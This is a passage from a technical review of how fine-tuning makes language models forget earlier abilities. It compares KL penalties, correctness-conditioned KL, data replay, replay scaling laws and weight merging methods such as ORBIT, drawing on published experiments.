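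Attempts to reduce the distance directly also give mixed results. In experiments by Diao and colleagues, adding a KL constraint to SFT reduced forgetting on one of three models and slightly increased it on the other two. We don't know how much the constraint reduced the distance in those runs, so the results don't rule out that distance causes forgetting. A better test would train several language models to the same target score and the same KL(π0‖π), using answers in different styles or with different numbers of confident conflicts. If distance is the cause, those models should forget roughly the same amount.

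## What does an explicit KL penalty add in reinforcement learning?

In most direct tests, an explicit KL penalty has done little to reduce forgetting, partly because reinforcement learning with a reliable checker often causes little forgetting anyway. The penalty has helped much more when researchers computed it on prompts from the old task, which makes the method very similar to replay.

### The best policy under the penalty

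The first section gave the best distribution under the objective E[r] − β KL(π‖π0) without deriving it. For a single prompt, the objective is

J = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log (π(y)/π0(y))

summed over all answers y. Written out in full, that distribution is

π\*(y) = π0(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π0(y)) + β log Z. Putting this into the objective gives

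J = β log Z − β KL(π‖π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so J is highest when π equals π\*.

With a reward of 1 or 0, the factor exp(r/β) is e^(1/β) for correct answers and 1 for wrong ones, so the odds of success rise by a factor of e^(1/β). A model that starts with a success rate of 20 percent has odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. At β = 1 the odds become 0.25 × 2.72 = 0.68, which is a success rate of 40 percent. At β = 0.1 they become 0.25 × 22,026 = 5,507, which is a success rate of 99.98 percent.

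*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also derives the optimum for a penalty in the other direction, KL(π0‖π). For the same starting success rate of 0.2, the two formulas give:

| β | Best success rate with KL(π‖π0) | Best success rate with KL(π0‖π) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.6% | 21.7% |
| 1 | 40.5% | 44.7% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 92.2% |
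| 0.05 | almost 100% | 96.0% |

A KL penalty in the usual direction with a small β therefore hardly limits success on the target task. The exception is a problem that the starting model almost never solves. If the starting model succeeds once in a million attempts, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 succeeds only 2.2 percent of the time. But reinforcement learning would rarely sample a correct answer to such a problem anyway.

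### What a small β can still do

The penalty can still affect which correct answers the model gives. At any β above zero, the optimal model gives them in their original proportions, whereas long training without a penalty can leave only the most common one, as in the previous section. But a smaller β pulls the model towards those proportions more weakly, so a very small β may have little effect within a normal training run.

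If every answer in a GRPO group earns the same reward, the reward contributes no gradient for that prompt. The only gradient then comes from the KL penalty, which pulls the model back towards its starting behaviour.

In practice, the penalty at a given β can be much larger than the formula implies. Going from a success rate of 0.2 to 1 requires a divergence of at least log(1/0.2) = 1.61, which gives a penalty of 0.16 at β = 0.1. A real model rarely gets there with the smallest possible divergence, and its divergence adds up over the tokens of an answer. If changes in wording add an average of 0.005 per token, a solution of 2,000 tokens accumulates a divergence of 10. The penalty is then 1 at β = 0.1, which equals the reward for a correct answer, and 0.01 at β = 0.001.

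### Which prompts the penalty covers

The usual penalty covers only target-task prompts, so it can protect other behaviour only by limiting changes to weights that both use.

For example, suppose we train the two-weight model from the first section to return 3 for the input (1, 1), and add a penalty for moving that output away from its starting value of 1. We use squared distance in place of KL and give the penalty the same weight as the target loss. Training then ends at the weights (1.5, 0.5), where the new output is 2 and the old answer has moved from 1 to 1.5. Without the penalty, the new output would reach 3 and the old answer would move to 2. The penalty halves both the learning and the forgetting, but stopping the unpenalized run when its output reached 2 would give the same weights.

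If the penalty instead applies to the old input, it works just as replay did in this model, and both answers are correct. A language model can change in more ways than this model can, so a penalty on target-task prompts may do better than early stopping if it discourages changes that earn no reward. But it may also just slow the learning.

### Training with and without the penalty

Chen and colleagues ran GRPO on their Llama and Qwen models with a KL penalty (β = 0.05, as in their main experiments) and without one (β = 0). They report similar trade-offs between gain and forgetting in nearly all cases, and conclude that the penalty doesn't explain why GRPO forgets less than SFT. Shenfeld and colleagues also found little forgetting in GRPO runs without a KL penalty.

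The exception was instruction following with the Llama models, where removing the penalty did change the trade-off. GRPO also forgot most on this task in the main comparison. On the other two tasks, there was almost no forgetting for the penalty to prevent. The experiment is good evidence that GRPO can retain prior abilities without a penalty, but it can't show how much a penalty helps when forgetting is severe. It also tested only one value of β above zero.

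A stronger penalty can reduce performance on the trained task. Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on competition maths and wanted its reasoning to stay easy for the starting model to follow. They measured this by the starting model's average surprise, −log π0, at the tokens the trained model wrote. The table compares plain GRPO with two strengths of the usual penalty. The maths score is the percentage of problems solved in at least one of four attempts, averaged over four test sets.

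| Training | Maths score | Surprise per token |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 200 steps | 55.56 | 0.129 |
| GRPO, 120 steps | 53.14 | 0.114 |
| GRPO with β = 0.001 | 55.24 | 0.131 |
| GRPO with β = 0.1 | 50.15 | 0.114 |

At β = 0.001, the penalty made almost no difference to either measure. At β = 0.1, it reduced the surprise but lowered the maths score by 5.4 points. Stopping plain GRPO after 120 steps reduced the surprise by the same amount and lowered the maths score by only 2.4 points. The scores have standard errors of about two points, so early stopping may not actually be better, but the penalty showed no advantage over it.

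Jiao and colleagues got a better result by having the model and a frozen copy of its starting version take turns writing each training answer, switching at random word boundaries. This model scored 54.85 on maths with a surprise of 0.118. Its reward depended on whether the frozen copy could continue its reasoning, which encouraged it to stay understandable.

Jiao and colleagues measured closeness to the starting model on maths problems. They didn't test whether the models kept their other abilities, and low surprise can also come from more predictable text. The experiment therefore shows the drawbacks a penalty can have, but not how much forgetting it prevents.

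### Penalizing drift only among correct answers

The ordinary penalty also protects the starting model's mistakes. If q is the starting model's success rate and s is the current one, the divergence splits into three parts:

KL(π0‖π) = KL(q‖s) + q KL(π0⁺‖π⁺) + (1 − q) KL(π0⁻‖π⁻)

Here π⁺ is the distribution over correct answers alone, π⁻ is the distribution over wrong ones, and KL(q‖s) compares the two success rates. The first term penalizes any change in the success rate, including an improvement. The last term penalizes changes among wrong answers, and at q = 0.2 it has four times the weight of the term for correct answers.

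*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* proposes to keep only the middle part. Its method, correctness-conditioned KL (CoKL), minimizes

L = L(GRPO) + β KL(π0⁺‖π⁺)

In theory, this lets the model reach perfect accuracy at any β, as long as its correct answers keep their original proportions. One term of the gradient raises the probability of correct answers that the starting model gave, and the other lowers the probability of correct answers that the current model gives. They cancel when the proportions match.

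The researchers trained Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on maths with reinforcement learning. They then used each resulting model as the starting model for 600 to 800 steps of training on chat, with another language model scoring the replies. For the penalties, they took 512 prompts from the maths training set and stored eight of the starting model's answers to each. None of the penalties applied to the chat prompts, so this experiment doesn't test the usual KL penalty on the target task.

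Each cell gives the average score on three maths tests, followed by the chat score. The chat scores have no fixed scale and can be negative.

| Training | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, after maths | 45.9 / −12.9 | 58.6 / −8.9 | 69.8 / −5.1 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 4.1 / 74.0 | 35.0 / 37.5 | 56.0 / 49.1 |
| KL(π‖π0), all answers | 34.4 / 61.1 | 41.2 / 38.3 | 23.6 / 37.3 |
| KL(π0‖π), all answers | 35.8 / 67.6 | 52.1 / 36.6 | 62.3 / 50.0 |
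| Training on stored correct answers | 36.8 / 69.3 | 52.2 / 36.7 | 62.2 / 51.1 |
| CoKL | 36.4 / 74.4 | 52.5 / 38.1 | 62.2 / 51.3 |

When models were trained here using GRPO without a KL penalty, the smallest lost over 90 percent of its maths score, and even the largest lost about a fifth. On-policy training therefore doesn't guarantee retention. These runs differ from those of Chen and colleagues in ways that could matter, including the reward, the length of training and the models having only recently acquired some of their maths skill. The maths tests also require an exact final answer, so some of the loss may come from a change in how the models present their answers.

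CoKL retained much more maths than GRPO alone and learned chat at least as well. But most of the retention seems to come from using old prompts, because an ordinary KL(π0‖π) penalty on the same prompts retained about as much. So did training on the stored correct answers, a form of replay. CoKL learned chat better than these two methods, but the difference was clear only on the smallest model.

The penalty in the usual direction, KL(π‖π0), did worse, and on the 4B model the maths score was lower than with no penalty. The researchers chose its β of 0.001 from three values tested on the 1.7B model, so poor tuning may explain the 4B result.

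The removal tests also suggest that CoKL's protection comes mainly from the stored answers. On the 1.7B model, CoKL avoided 75 percent of the maths loss that GRPO had without a penalty. Without the term that trains on stored correct answers, it avoided only 4 percent. Without the other term, it still avoided 73 percent but improved slightly less at chat.

It is less obvious why CoKL protects maths accuracy at all. A model that solves an old problem only 1 percent of the time has a CoKL penalty of zero if its rare correct answers keep their original proportions. The explanation may lie in how the training program estimates the penalty. It samples eight new answers to each maths prompt, and if none is correct, it can't compute the second term and trains only on the stored correct answers. On average, this adds a push towards a higher success rate of strength

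β (1 − s)⁸/s

With β = 1, this value is 13 at a success rate of 0.05, 0.84 at 0.2 and 0.008 at 0.5. The estimate therefore helps most with problems that the model has almost stopped solving. The smallest model got all eight answers wrong in 16 percent of groups, and the largest did so in 3 percent.

The researchers also tried adding a term that raised the probability of correct maths answers whenever the success rate fell below that of the starting model. It didn't consistently improve retention, and it reduced chat scores on all three models. They take this as a sign that forgetting comes more from drift among correct answers than from a fall in their total probability. This is hard to accept because the maths score estimates that total probability on the test problems. The extra term may have added little because the estimate of CoKL already had a similar effect.

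Using old prompts also takes time. On the 0.6B model, the first training step took 323 seconds with CoKL and 205 with plain GRPO.

### From InstructGPT to current practice

OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), had separate terms for two different problems. Its reward came from a model trained on human preferences, and a policy can learn to exploit the errors of such a model. According to *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the KL penalty was there to limit this over-optimization. The term for pretraining text, described in the first section, was there to repair benchmark losses and had its own weight γ:

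J = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π0) + γ E[log π(pretraining text)]

Here π0 is the model after supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI used the name PPO, after the reinforcement learning algorithm, for the version with γ = 0, and PPO-ptx for the version with pretraining text. Both versions had the KL penalty, so at the strength OpenAI used, it evidently didn't prevent the benchmark losses that the second term was meant to repair.

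Whether developers use a KL penalty depends largely on the source of the reward. According to Lambert, most implementations of training from human feedback still used one as of 2026. The reference model is usually the instruction-tuned model, but it can be an earlier checkpoint from the same reinforcement learning run. Lambert considers over-optimization unavoidable with a learned reward. Over-optimized models may repeat text, suddenly change language or produce strings of special characters. A KL penalty can limit these problems even if it doesn't help preserve unrelated abilities.

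Training with a checker needs that protection less, and some recipes omit the penalty to encourage exploration. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* gives two examples: DAPO, an open system for large-scale reinforcement learning, and SimpleTIR, a 2025 method for teaching models to use tools over several turns. Other recipes keep a very small penalty. Jiao and colleagues describe β = 0.001 as the documented default for their setup, and that value changed almost nothing in their experiment.

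It is therefore reasonable to leave out the penalty in a short run with a reliable checker, as long as the developer tests retention afterwards. With a learned reward, there is a good case for keeping it, though mainly to protect against errors in the reward. If a particular old ability matters, the chat experiments suggest including prompts that use it, since models trained with such prompts kept far more of their maths ability than those trained with plain GRPO in nearly every case.

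## How much does replaying old data help?

Replay usually reduces forgetting, sometimes with very little old data. In models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, mixing in 1 percent pretraining text prevented much of the rise in pretraining loss from fine-tuning. There is less evidence on larger models. Replay seems to protect mainly the abilities that the replayed data covers.

### What replay does to each step

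With a share ρ of old data, the average update becomes

θ ← θ − η [(1 − ρ) ∇L(target) + ρ ∇L(old)]

If the old data come from the model's own pretraining, the gradient from the old data is small at first, because pretraining has already reduced the loss on them. The gradient grows as the model gets worse on the old data, and each training step then also pushes the model to reduce those errors. Replay therefore opposes only changes that worsen predictions on the old data, whereas the usual KL penalty opposes any change in the model's answers to target-task prompts.

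A small share of old data can be enough because different weights can often solve the new task equally well. In the two-weight model, every point on the line between (2, 1) and (1, 2) gives the right answer on the new task, so training on the old example can move the weights along that line without hurting performance on the new task. But with a small share, this movement is slow. At ρ = 1 percent, the error on the new task shrinks about 400 times as fast as the remaining error on the old one, compared with about 7 times at 50 percent. A small share of replay can therefore fail just because the run is too short.

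The timing of replay also matters. Suppose we train the two-weight model on the new example alone, which takes it to (2, 1), and then on the old example alone. The old input uses only w1, so training lowers w1 to 1 and stops at (1, 1). This makes the old answer correct again, but the new output drops from 3 to 2. Mixing the examples throughout training avoids this, and so does alternating between them in many short stages.

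### Which old data, and when

The obvious data to replay is what the starting model was trained on, but most developers of open models don't release it. A public dataset can be used instead. The model then also learns that dataset's peculiarities, so some of the training changes the model's behavior instead of preserving it.

The starting model can also write the replay data, so the developer needs no old data. If we sample its text without adjusting its probabilities, the expected gradient on that text is exactly zero at the starting weights, and replay works as a KL(π0‖π) penalty on prompts that the developer chooses. Like an ordinary KL penalty, this method also preserves the starting model's mistakes, and it covers only the behaviour that the prompts bring out.

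In *MSSR*, Lu, He and colleagues (2026) study when to replay old data. They trained LoRA adapters on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, first on general instructions, then on grade-school maths, then on competition maths. Their method lengthens the gaps between replay sessions as training goes on, reduces the share of old data, and favours examples that the model seems likely to have forgotten, judging by their loss and the time since their last use. The table gives the average score, in percent, on MMLU, GSM8K and a competition maths test.

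| Training | Mistral, 7B | Llama 3.1, 8B | Qwen2.5, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 48.5 | 52.5 | 52.1 |
| Replay at fixed intervals | 49.2 | 53.0 | 52.8 |
| Adaptive replay | 50.8 | 54.4 | 54.5 |

Fixed replay added less than a point, and the adaptive schedule added about another point and a half. Not all of this gain came from reduced forgetting, because adaptive replay also raised the competition maths score by 2.1 to 3.1 points over no replay. The models learned competition maths last, so no later training could have made them forget it.

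### A formula for the rise in pretraining loss

The most systematic study of the replay share comes from Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*. They pretrained five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on web text, then fine-tuned all the weights on raw text from one of 12 domains, including scientific papers, emails, computer code and Wikipedia. They varied the amount of target text from 300,000 to 30 million tokens and the replay share from 0 to 5 percent, which made 1,500 runs. They measured forgetting as the rise in loss on the pretraining data and fitted this formula to it:

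rise = A D^β/((1 + Bρ)N)^α + E

- N is the number of parameters in the model.
- D is the number of different target tokens available.
- ρ is the replay share.
- A sets the overall scale of forgetting in a domain.
- α and β set how fast forgetting falls with model size and grows with the amount of target data. (They have nothing to do with the LoRA and KL settings of the same names.)
- B measures how well replay works. It multiplies the model's size, so replay reduces forgetting as if the model were larger.
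- E is a remainder that replay doesn't remove.

For scientific papers from arXiv, the fitted values are A = 1,523, α = 0.74, β = 0.30, B = 544 and E = 0.06. For the model with 109 million parameters and 30 million target tokens, A D^β is about 267,000 and N^α about 887,000, so the predicted rise without replay is 0.30 + 0.06 = 0.36. With 1 percent replay, 1 + Bρ is 6.44, which divides the first term by 6.44^0.74 = 3.97 and lowers the predicted rise to 0.08 + 0.06 = 0.14. The typical pretraining token becomes about 30 percent less likely without replay and 13 percent less likely with it.

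The benefit varies a lot between domains. These are the formula's predictions for the same model and amount of data:

| Target domain | No replay | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated maths exercises | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Scientific papers | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Wikipedia | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

The maths exercises are least like the pretraining text, and even 0.1 percent replay removes most of the damage from training on them. Wikipedia resembles the pretraining text, so training on it does little damage and replay helps little. Larger models are also damaged less, so replay helps them less. For the 1.27-billion-parameter model trained on scientific papers, the predicted rise is only 0.11 without replay and 0.07 with 1 percent replay.

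Bethune and colleagues conclude that 1 percent of pretraining data "prevents the model from forgetting the pretraining set". That is too strong, because their formula still predicts a rise of about 0.09 to 0.14 in these three cases. E, which is 0.05 or 0.06 in every domain, often makes up most of what remains. They attribute E to the learning rate. Pretraining ended at a very low rate, and fine-tuning at a higher one undoes some of the improvement made at the end of pretraining, regardless of the data.

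The formula fits well, with a mean error of 0.49 percent of the total loss. At a loss of 3, that is about 0.015, which is small compared with a rise in loss of 0.36 but not compared with the difference between 1 and 5 percent replay on Wikipedia. When fitted only to models of up to 334 million parameters and datasets of up to 3 million tokens, the formula predicted the larger runs with an error of 0.83 percent.

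The models with replay didn't forget less just because they learned less. The study avoids this common problem in comparisons of forgetting by measuring each run at the point where its loss on held-out target text was lowest, and replay hardly changed that lowest loss.

However, the study covers only full fine-tuning on raw text, and it measures loss rather than benchmark scores, so it can't show which abilities suffered. A developer who fine-tunes an 8-billion-parameter assistant on questions and answers can't assume that 1 percent replay will be enough to preserve its maths or instruction following.

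The amount of old text can be small in absolute terms too. In one run with 1 percent replay, the model reached its best target loss after about 1,800 steps, having seen only about 590,000 pretraining tokens. Reusing a small stock of old text worked when the target dataset was also small. With more target data, training took longer, and the model saw the old text so many times that it began to memorize it instead of keeping its general ability to predict.

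### When replay helps the target task

Kotha and Liang (2026) report in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* that replay can help a model learn more of the new task, even though it takes up part of the training. They pretrained models with 150 million parameters on web text and fine-tuned them on 4 million tokens of maths, code or instructions. They chose the learning rate and number of epochs separately for the version without replay, so it was a strong baseline.

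They measure the benefit as data efficiency, which is how many times more target data ordinary fine-tuning would need to reach the same loss on held-out target text. With the best replay share, this was 1.87 for instructions, 1.49 for maths and 1.09 for code. (A figure caption in the paper gives 1.87 as the value for maths instead of instructions.) The replay shares started at 25 percent, far larger than those of Bethune and colleagues.

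How much replay helps depends on how rare the target data were in pretraining. When Kotha and Liang moved three quarters of the target data into pretraining, replay no longer helped and sometimes did harm. Replay became harmful at lower amounts for code, which was almost absent from the web text, than for maths or instructions.

They also tested two tasks on 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models. In web navigation, accuracy was 32.86 percent without replay, and mixing in general instruction data raised it by up to 4.5 percent, presumably percentage points. In Basque, training on 200 million tokens of text with replayed web pages raised the score on a commonsense test by up to 2 percent over training on the Basque text alone. They took the web navigation training settings from an earlier paper rather than choosing new ones, so better settings might remove part of that gain. None of these experiments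 measured forgetting.

Kotha and Liang suggest two explanations. The loss jumps during the first steps of fine-tuning, and replay may reduce that jump or give the model more steps to recover from it. Replay may also keep the model from overfitting a small dataset. In a simple linear regression with few new data points, replay reduced overfitting, but directly penalizing large changes from the pretrained solution reduced it more. If language models behave similarly, a better way to limit overfitting could give the same benefit without old data. Weight decay, the most obvious candidate, didn't do as well as replay in their experiments.

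Other studies found that replay can hurt performance on the target task. In the Brazilian study of clinical guidelines, 50 percent replay lowered scores on the target tests by up to 6.3 points. In a small test on emails, Bethune and colleagues also found that the target loss fell and then rose as the replay share grew.

These results can be consistent with each other. Replay can improve learning by limiting memorization when the target data are scarce and the model would otherwise memorize them, but it dilutes the target data when the model could still learn more from them. The choice of old data probably matters too. For example, replaying general instructions may help a model learn to follow instructions on websites.

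### Replay in a 120-billion-parameter model

Jupiter-N is a recent example of replay in a much larger model. Drayson (2026), in *Jupiter-N Technical Report*, describes how Locai Labs adapted Nemotron 3 Super, an NVIDIA model with 120 billion parameters, to Welsh, British culture and work in a computer terminal. NVIDIA has released the model's training data, so Locai Labs could combine original data with generated data. The mixture contained three sets for replay:

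- 15,000 examples from Nemotron's original instruction training.
- 8,200 answers that the unmodified model wrote to chat and instruction prompts.
- About 2,060 of its answers with written reasoning.

Together they make up 22 percent of the examples. Locai Labs shuffled them with the new data and trained a rank-16 LoRA adapter for one epoch.

| Test | Nemotron 3 Super | Jupiter-N |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal tasks | 43.6 | 52.7 |
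| Knowledge questions in Welsh | 56.0 | 61.25 |
| IFEval, without reasoning | 79.85 | 80.96 |
| IFEval, with reasoning | 90.20 | 90.20 |
| GSM8K | 93.56 | 94.01 |

The model learned the new tasks and lost nothing on GSM8K or IFEval. Drayson credits the replay but didn't train the large model without it. A small adapter trained for one epoch at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ might have caused little forgetting anyway. GSM8K is also an easy test for a model of this size, and the difference there is about six questions.

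In trials on a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model, training without generated replay lowered IFEval from 88.7 to 86.1 percent and GSM8K from 85.8 to 81.7. With generated replay, IFEval was 88.2 but GSM8K was 81.1. The replay prompts asked for chat and instruction following, which may explain why instruction following recovered and maths didn't. Other settings also changed between the trials, so the comparison is only suggestive. In a later trial, adding generated Welsh conversations lowered IFEval (with reasoning switched off) from 80.0 to 76.9, even though the mixture included replay.

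### A hundred tasks in a row

*Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested how replay works together with other methods by training Qwen3-4B-Base on 100 small sets of questions and answers, one after another. It did this for random strings of symbols, invented facts and real facts, then measured how many questions from all 100 sets the model could still answer correctly. This measures how well the model retained earlier fine-tuning, not the abilities it had before fine-tuning.

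The model couldn't keep any earlier examples. Before each new set, it wrote up to 300 replay texts from a single special token, and during training it had to match the probabilities that its previous version gave on those texts. The researchers combined this with three other methods in all 16 possible ways, with three seeds each:

- Merged LoRA adds each adapter to the model's weights after its task and starts a new one. The alternative is to keep training the same adapter throughout.
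- Self-distillation keeps the model's predictions on the new questions close to those of its previous version.
- Synaptic intelligence penalizes changes to weights that did much of the earlier learning.

Averaged over all combinations of the other methods, replay raised the final score by 9.5 to 19.3 points, and merged LoRA raised it by 5.9 to 20.5 points. These averages don't show how much the effect of each method depends on the other. The table shows the percentage of answers that the model still knew at the end.

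| Method | Symbols | Invented facts | Real facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Replay alone | 4.2 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| Merged LoRA alone | 1.7 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Replay and merged LoRA | 16.6 | 32.4 | 48.2 |
| All four methods | 18.5 | 41.8 | 44.3 |

On real facts, combining replay with merged LoRA gained 46.9 points, while their separate gains add up to only 13.9. This is probably because a single rank-32 adapter has too little capacity for 100 tasks. Replay gives the model examples of what to preserve, but with a single adapter, every new task still has to change the weights along the same few directions. Merged LoRA uses a new adapter for each task, so the total change can have a much higher rank.

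The other two methods helped less consistently. Self-distillation improved the final score on average, but it helped less on both kinds of facts when replay was already in use. Zhang and colleagues used a high learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁴ with batches of eight examples, and didn't vary it. Gentler settings might have caused less forgetting for replay to repair.

Training badly damaged the model's original abilities. Before training, it averaged 69.4 percent on three maths tests and one knowledge test. After 100 tasks with replay, synaptic intelligence and merged LoRA, its average fell to 13.0 percent for invented facts and 13.4 percent for real ones. The replay texts imitated the short questions and answers of earlier tasks, so they did little to preserve its maths ability. O-LoRA keeps each task's adapter and trains new ones to use different directions. Its averages were higher, at 26.8 and 28.8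 percent, but still more than 40 points below the starting model's.

### Costs, and how to count them

Replay needs extra training. If a share ρ of the training tokens is replay data, a model needs 1/(1 − ρ) times as many tokens in total to see the same number of target tokens. That is about 1 percent more at a share of 1 percent, twice as many at 50 percent and eight times as many at 87.5 percent. If the replay data has to be generated, that also takes time.

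Replay can add old data to the target data or replace some of it, which makes comparisons with other methods ambiguous. Suppose ordinary fine-tuning uses 10 million target tokens, counting repeats, and the replay share is 20 percent. If the target tokens are held equal, the replay run has 12.5 million tokens, 2.5 million of them old. If the total is held equal, it has 8 million target tokens and 2 million old ones. The longer run shows what replay adds when there is compute to spare, and the shorter one shows whether replay is worth the target training it displaces. It is best to report both, and to give the method without replay as many updates as the longer run, since extra updates at a lower learning rate can reduce forgetting by themselves.

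Replay's share should be measured in tokens that count towards the loss, because its share of examples can mislead. In Jupiter-N's data, replay makes up 22 percent of the examples but only about 10 percent of the tokens, because the terminal sessions average nearly 20,000 tokens each. But training used sequences of 2,048 tokens, and Drayson doesn't say whether longer examples were split or cut short. If they were cut short, replay's share of the tokens could have been around 30 percent.

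## Can merging with the original model restore lost abilities?

Merging a fine-tuned model with its starting model can restore much of what it lost, but it usually undoes some of the new learning. Merging has worked best when training continued afterward. It has been less reliable when the merged model was used without further training, and for two well-known models, mixing in even a small share of the original weights did harm.

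### Why a mixture of two models can work

The basic method is interpolation, the weighted average from the first section, here with θ1 for the fine-tuned weights:

θ(λ) = (1 − λ) θ0 + λ θ1

Averaging the weights of two arbitrary networks usually produces a network that doesn't work. Take a network with two hidden units that computes 3 max(0, x) + max(0, −x). Swapping the two units gives a second network with exactly the same output. The input weights are (1, −1) in the first network and (−1, 1) in the second, so their average is (0, 0), and the merged network returns 0 for every input. Networks trained from different random weights have this problem, and *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) aligns such networks before averaging them. A fine-tuned model largely avoids the problem because it keeps the starting model's units in the same order.

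A shared start can even make the trade better than proportional. Suppose fine-tuning changed the weights so little that each loss is roughly a quadratic function along the line between the two models. The starting model is near a minimum of the old loss and the fine-tuned model is near a minimum of the new one, so

rise in old loss ≈ λ² × (rise after full fine-tuning)

remaining target loss ≈ (1 − λ)² × (target loss before fine-tuning)

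with both target losses counted from their minimum. At λ = 0.5, the merged model has a quarter of the forgetting and three quarters of the improvement. At λ = 0.7, it has 49 percent of the forgetting and 91 percent of the improvement. Benchmark scores needn't follow these curves, and the approximation breaks down when the two models are far apart.

For LoRA, interpolation only rescales the adapter:

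(1 − λ) W0 + λ (W0 + (α/r) AB) = W0 + λ (α/r) AB

A developer can therefore try several values of λ without retraining. (Multiplying both A and B by λ would scale the update by λ² instead.) The hundred-task experiments, by contrast, merged each LoRA adapter at full strength.

Other merging methods use only some of the weight changes from fine-tuning. TIES keeps the largest changes in each fine-tuned model, uses these changes across all the models to choose whether each weight should rise or fall, and combines the changes that go in the chosen direction. With a single fine-tuned model, only the first step has any effect. DARE drops a randomly chosen fraction p of the changes and divides the rest by 1 − p, which keeps the expected change in every weight the same.

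Researchers used interpolation to reduce forgetting before the current generation of models. *ORBIT* (Verma, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2022), in which Wortsman and others interpolated between a pretrained model and its fine-tuned version. According to Harmon and colleagues, *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Yong Lin and others, 2024) reported that reinforcement learning from human feedback causes forgetting and that averaging models reduces it.

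### Strong training followed by a cautious merge

The best evidence for merging comes from the publisher Thomson Reuters. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes adapting two open Qwen models, with 397 and 35 billion parameters, to legal, tax and news work. Both models could already follow instructions and reason. Continued pretraining on documents weakened those abilities more than their other abilities, even though a third of the training text was replay.

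The team first tried LoRA, lower learning rates and shorter training. Each preserved more general ability but reduced learning in the target domain by a similar amount. After the usual post-training, none of the resulting models beat one that had skipped continued pretraining, either in the target domain or in general ability.

Chen and colleagues then trained at four learning rates, from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁵, on 20, 40, 100 or 200 billion tokens. They merged each checkpoint with its starting model at values of λ from 0.1 to 1 and gave every merged model the same amount of post-training. Merging with a well-chosen λ recovered most of the general ability lost during continued pretraining. The best models combined strong training with a low λ, and they beat the model without continued pretraining both in the target domain and on general tests. The paper plots these results as standardized averages,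 which show which runs did best but not by how many points.

The finished large model also did well, averaging 76.7 percent over nine kinds of general ability, compared with 73.5 for the Qwen model it started from. About three quarters of that rise comes from long inputs, where the score went from 53.0 to 75.3. Coding fell from 43.9 to 39.9. These scores don't show what merging contributed, because the model later went through preference training, which included rehearsal of general skills, and reinforcement learning.

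In *MergeBench*, He, Zeng and colleagues (2025) studied a different use of merging. They started from Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and trained five specialists from each, in instruction following, maths, languages other than English, code and safety. They then merged the five specialists using eight different methods and measured how well the merged models retained general knowledge, reading comprehension, question answering and translation from French.

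Methods that gave the specialists' changes a smaller coefficient forgot less but did worse on the five specialties. Methods that kept only selected changes, including TIES, also preserved old abilities well. DARE did worse, possibly because it makes the total change longer. At a drop rate of p = 0.9, each surviving change becomes ten times as large and the total change becomes about √10, or 3.2, times as long, whereas trimming can only shorten it.

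The merged models retained more of the original model's abilities than did a single model trained on all five kinds of data, but the single model generally did better on the specialties. This comparison shows a tradeoff between learning and retention, not an improvement in both from merging.

### Merging during training

Sometimes no mixture of the original and fine-tuned models works well. Verma and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B to recommend products. Each product had a code of four new tokens, and the model predicted the code of a customer's next purchase from their earlier ones. The average score on eight text benchmarks fell from 35.7 to about 15.5 percent, which is close to guessing. Nearly all of this loss happened in the first 2,000 of 50,000 training steps. When they interpolated between the two models afterwards, no value of λ gave a model that was good at both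 text and recommendations.

Their method, ORBIT, merges whenever the model has moved too far. It measures distance by sign dissimilarity, the share of weights that have changed from positive to negative or the reverse. If this share exceeds a limit after a training step, ORBIT moves the weights halfway back,

θ ← (θ + θ0)/2

and training continues from there. An earlier method, Soup-to-Go, does the same at fixed intervals.

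The table gives the average text score, then the percentage of cases in which the model's ten suggestions included the customer's next product. The three columns for the 1B model use reviews of different kinds of product.

| Method | 1B, sports | 1B, toys | 1B, beauty | 4B, sports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 35.7 / 0 | 35.7 / 0 | 35.7 / 0 | 57.0 / 0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.5 / 3.8 | 15.6 / 6.6 | 15.7 / 6.1 | 15.6 / 3.6 |
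| Soup-to-Go, every 2,000 steps | 30.3 / 2.2 | 28.6 / 4.4 | 26.4 / 3.6 | 48.1 / 2.5 |
| ORBIT, limit 0.7% | 28.9 / 2.4 | 31.0 / 4.4 | 30.5 / 3.9 | 47.9 / 2.6 |

With both methods, the models kept most of their text ability and learned well over half as much about recommendations as they did with ordinary fine-tuning. ORBIT was clearly better than Soup-to-Go on toys and beauty products, but the two were about equal on sports products at both model sizes. So merging repeatedly seems to matter more than using distance to decide when to merge.

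Verma and colleagues also tried penalizing distance from the starting weights, which preserved almost no text ability. In their comparison, ordinary fine-tuning used a peak learning rate of 0.02, while the merging runs used a constant 0.001 and trained for up to four times as many steps. Some of the retention in the merging runs may therefore come from the lower learning rate.

### Where merging did harm

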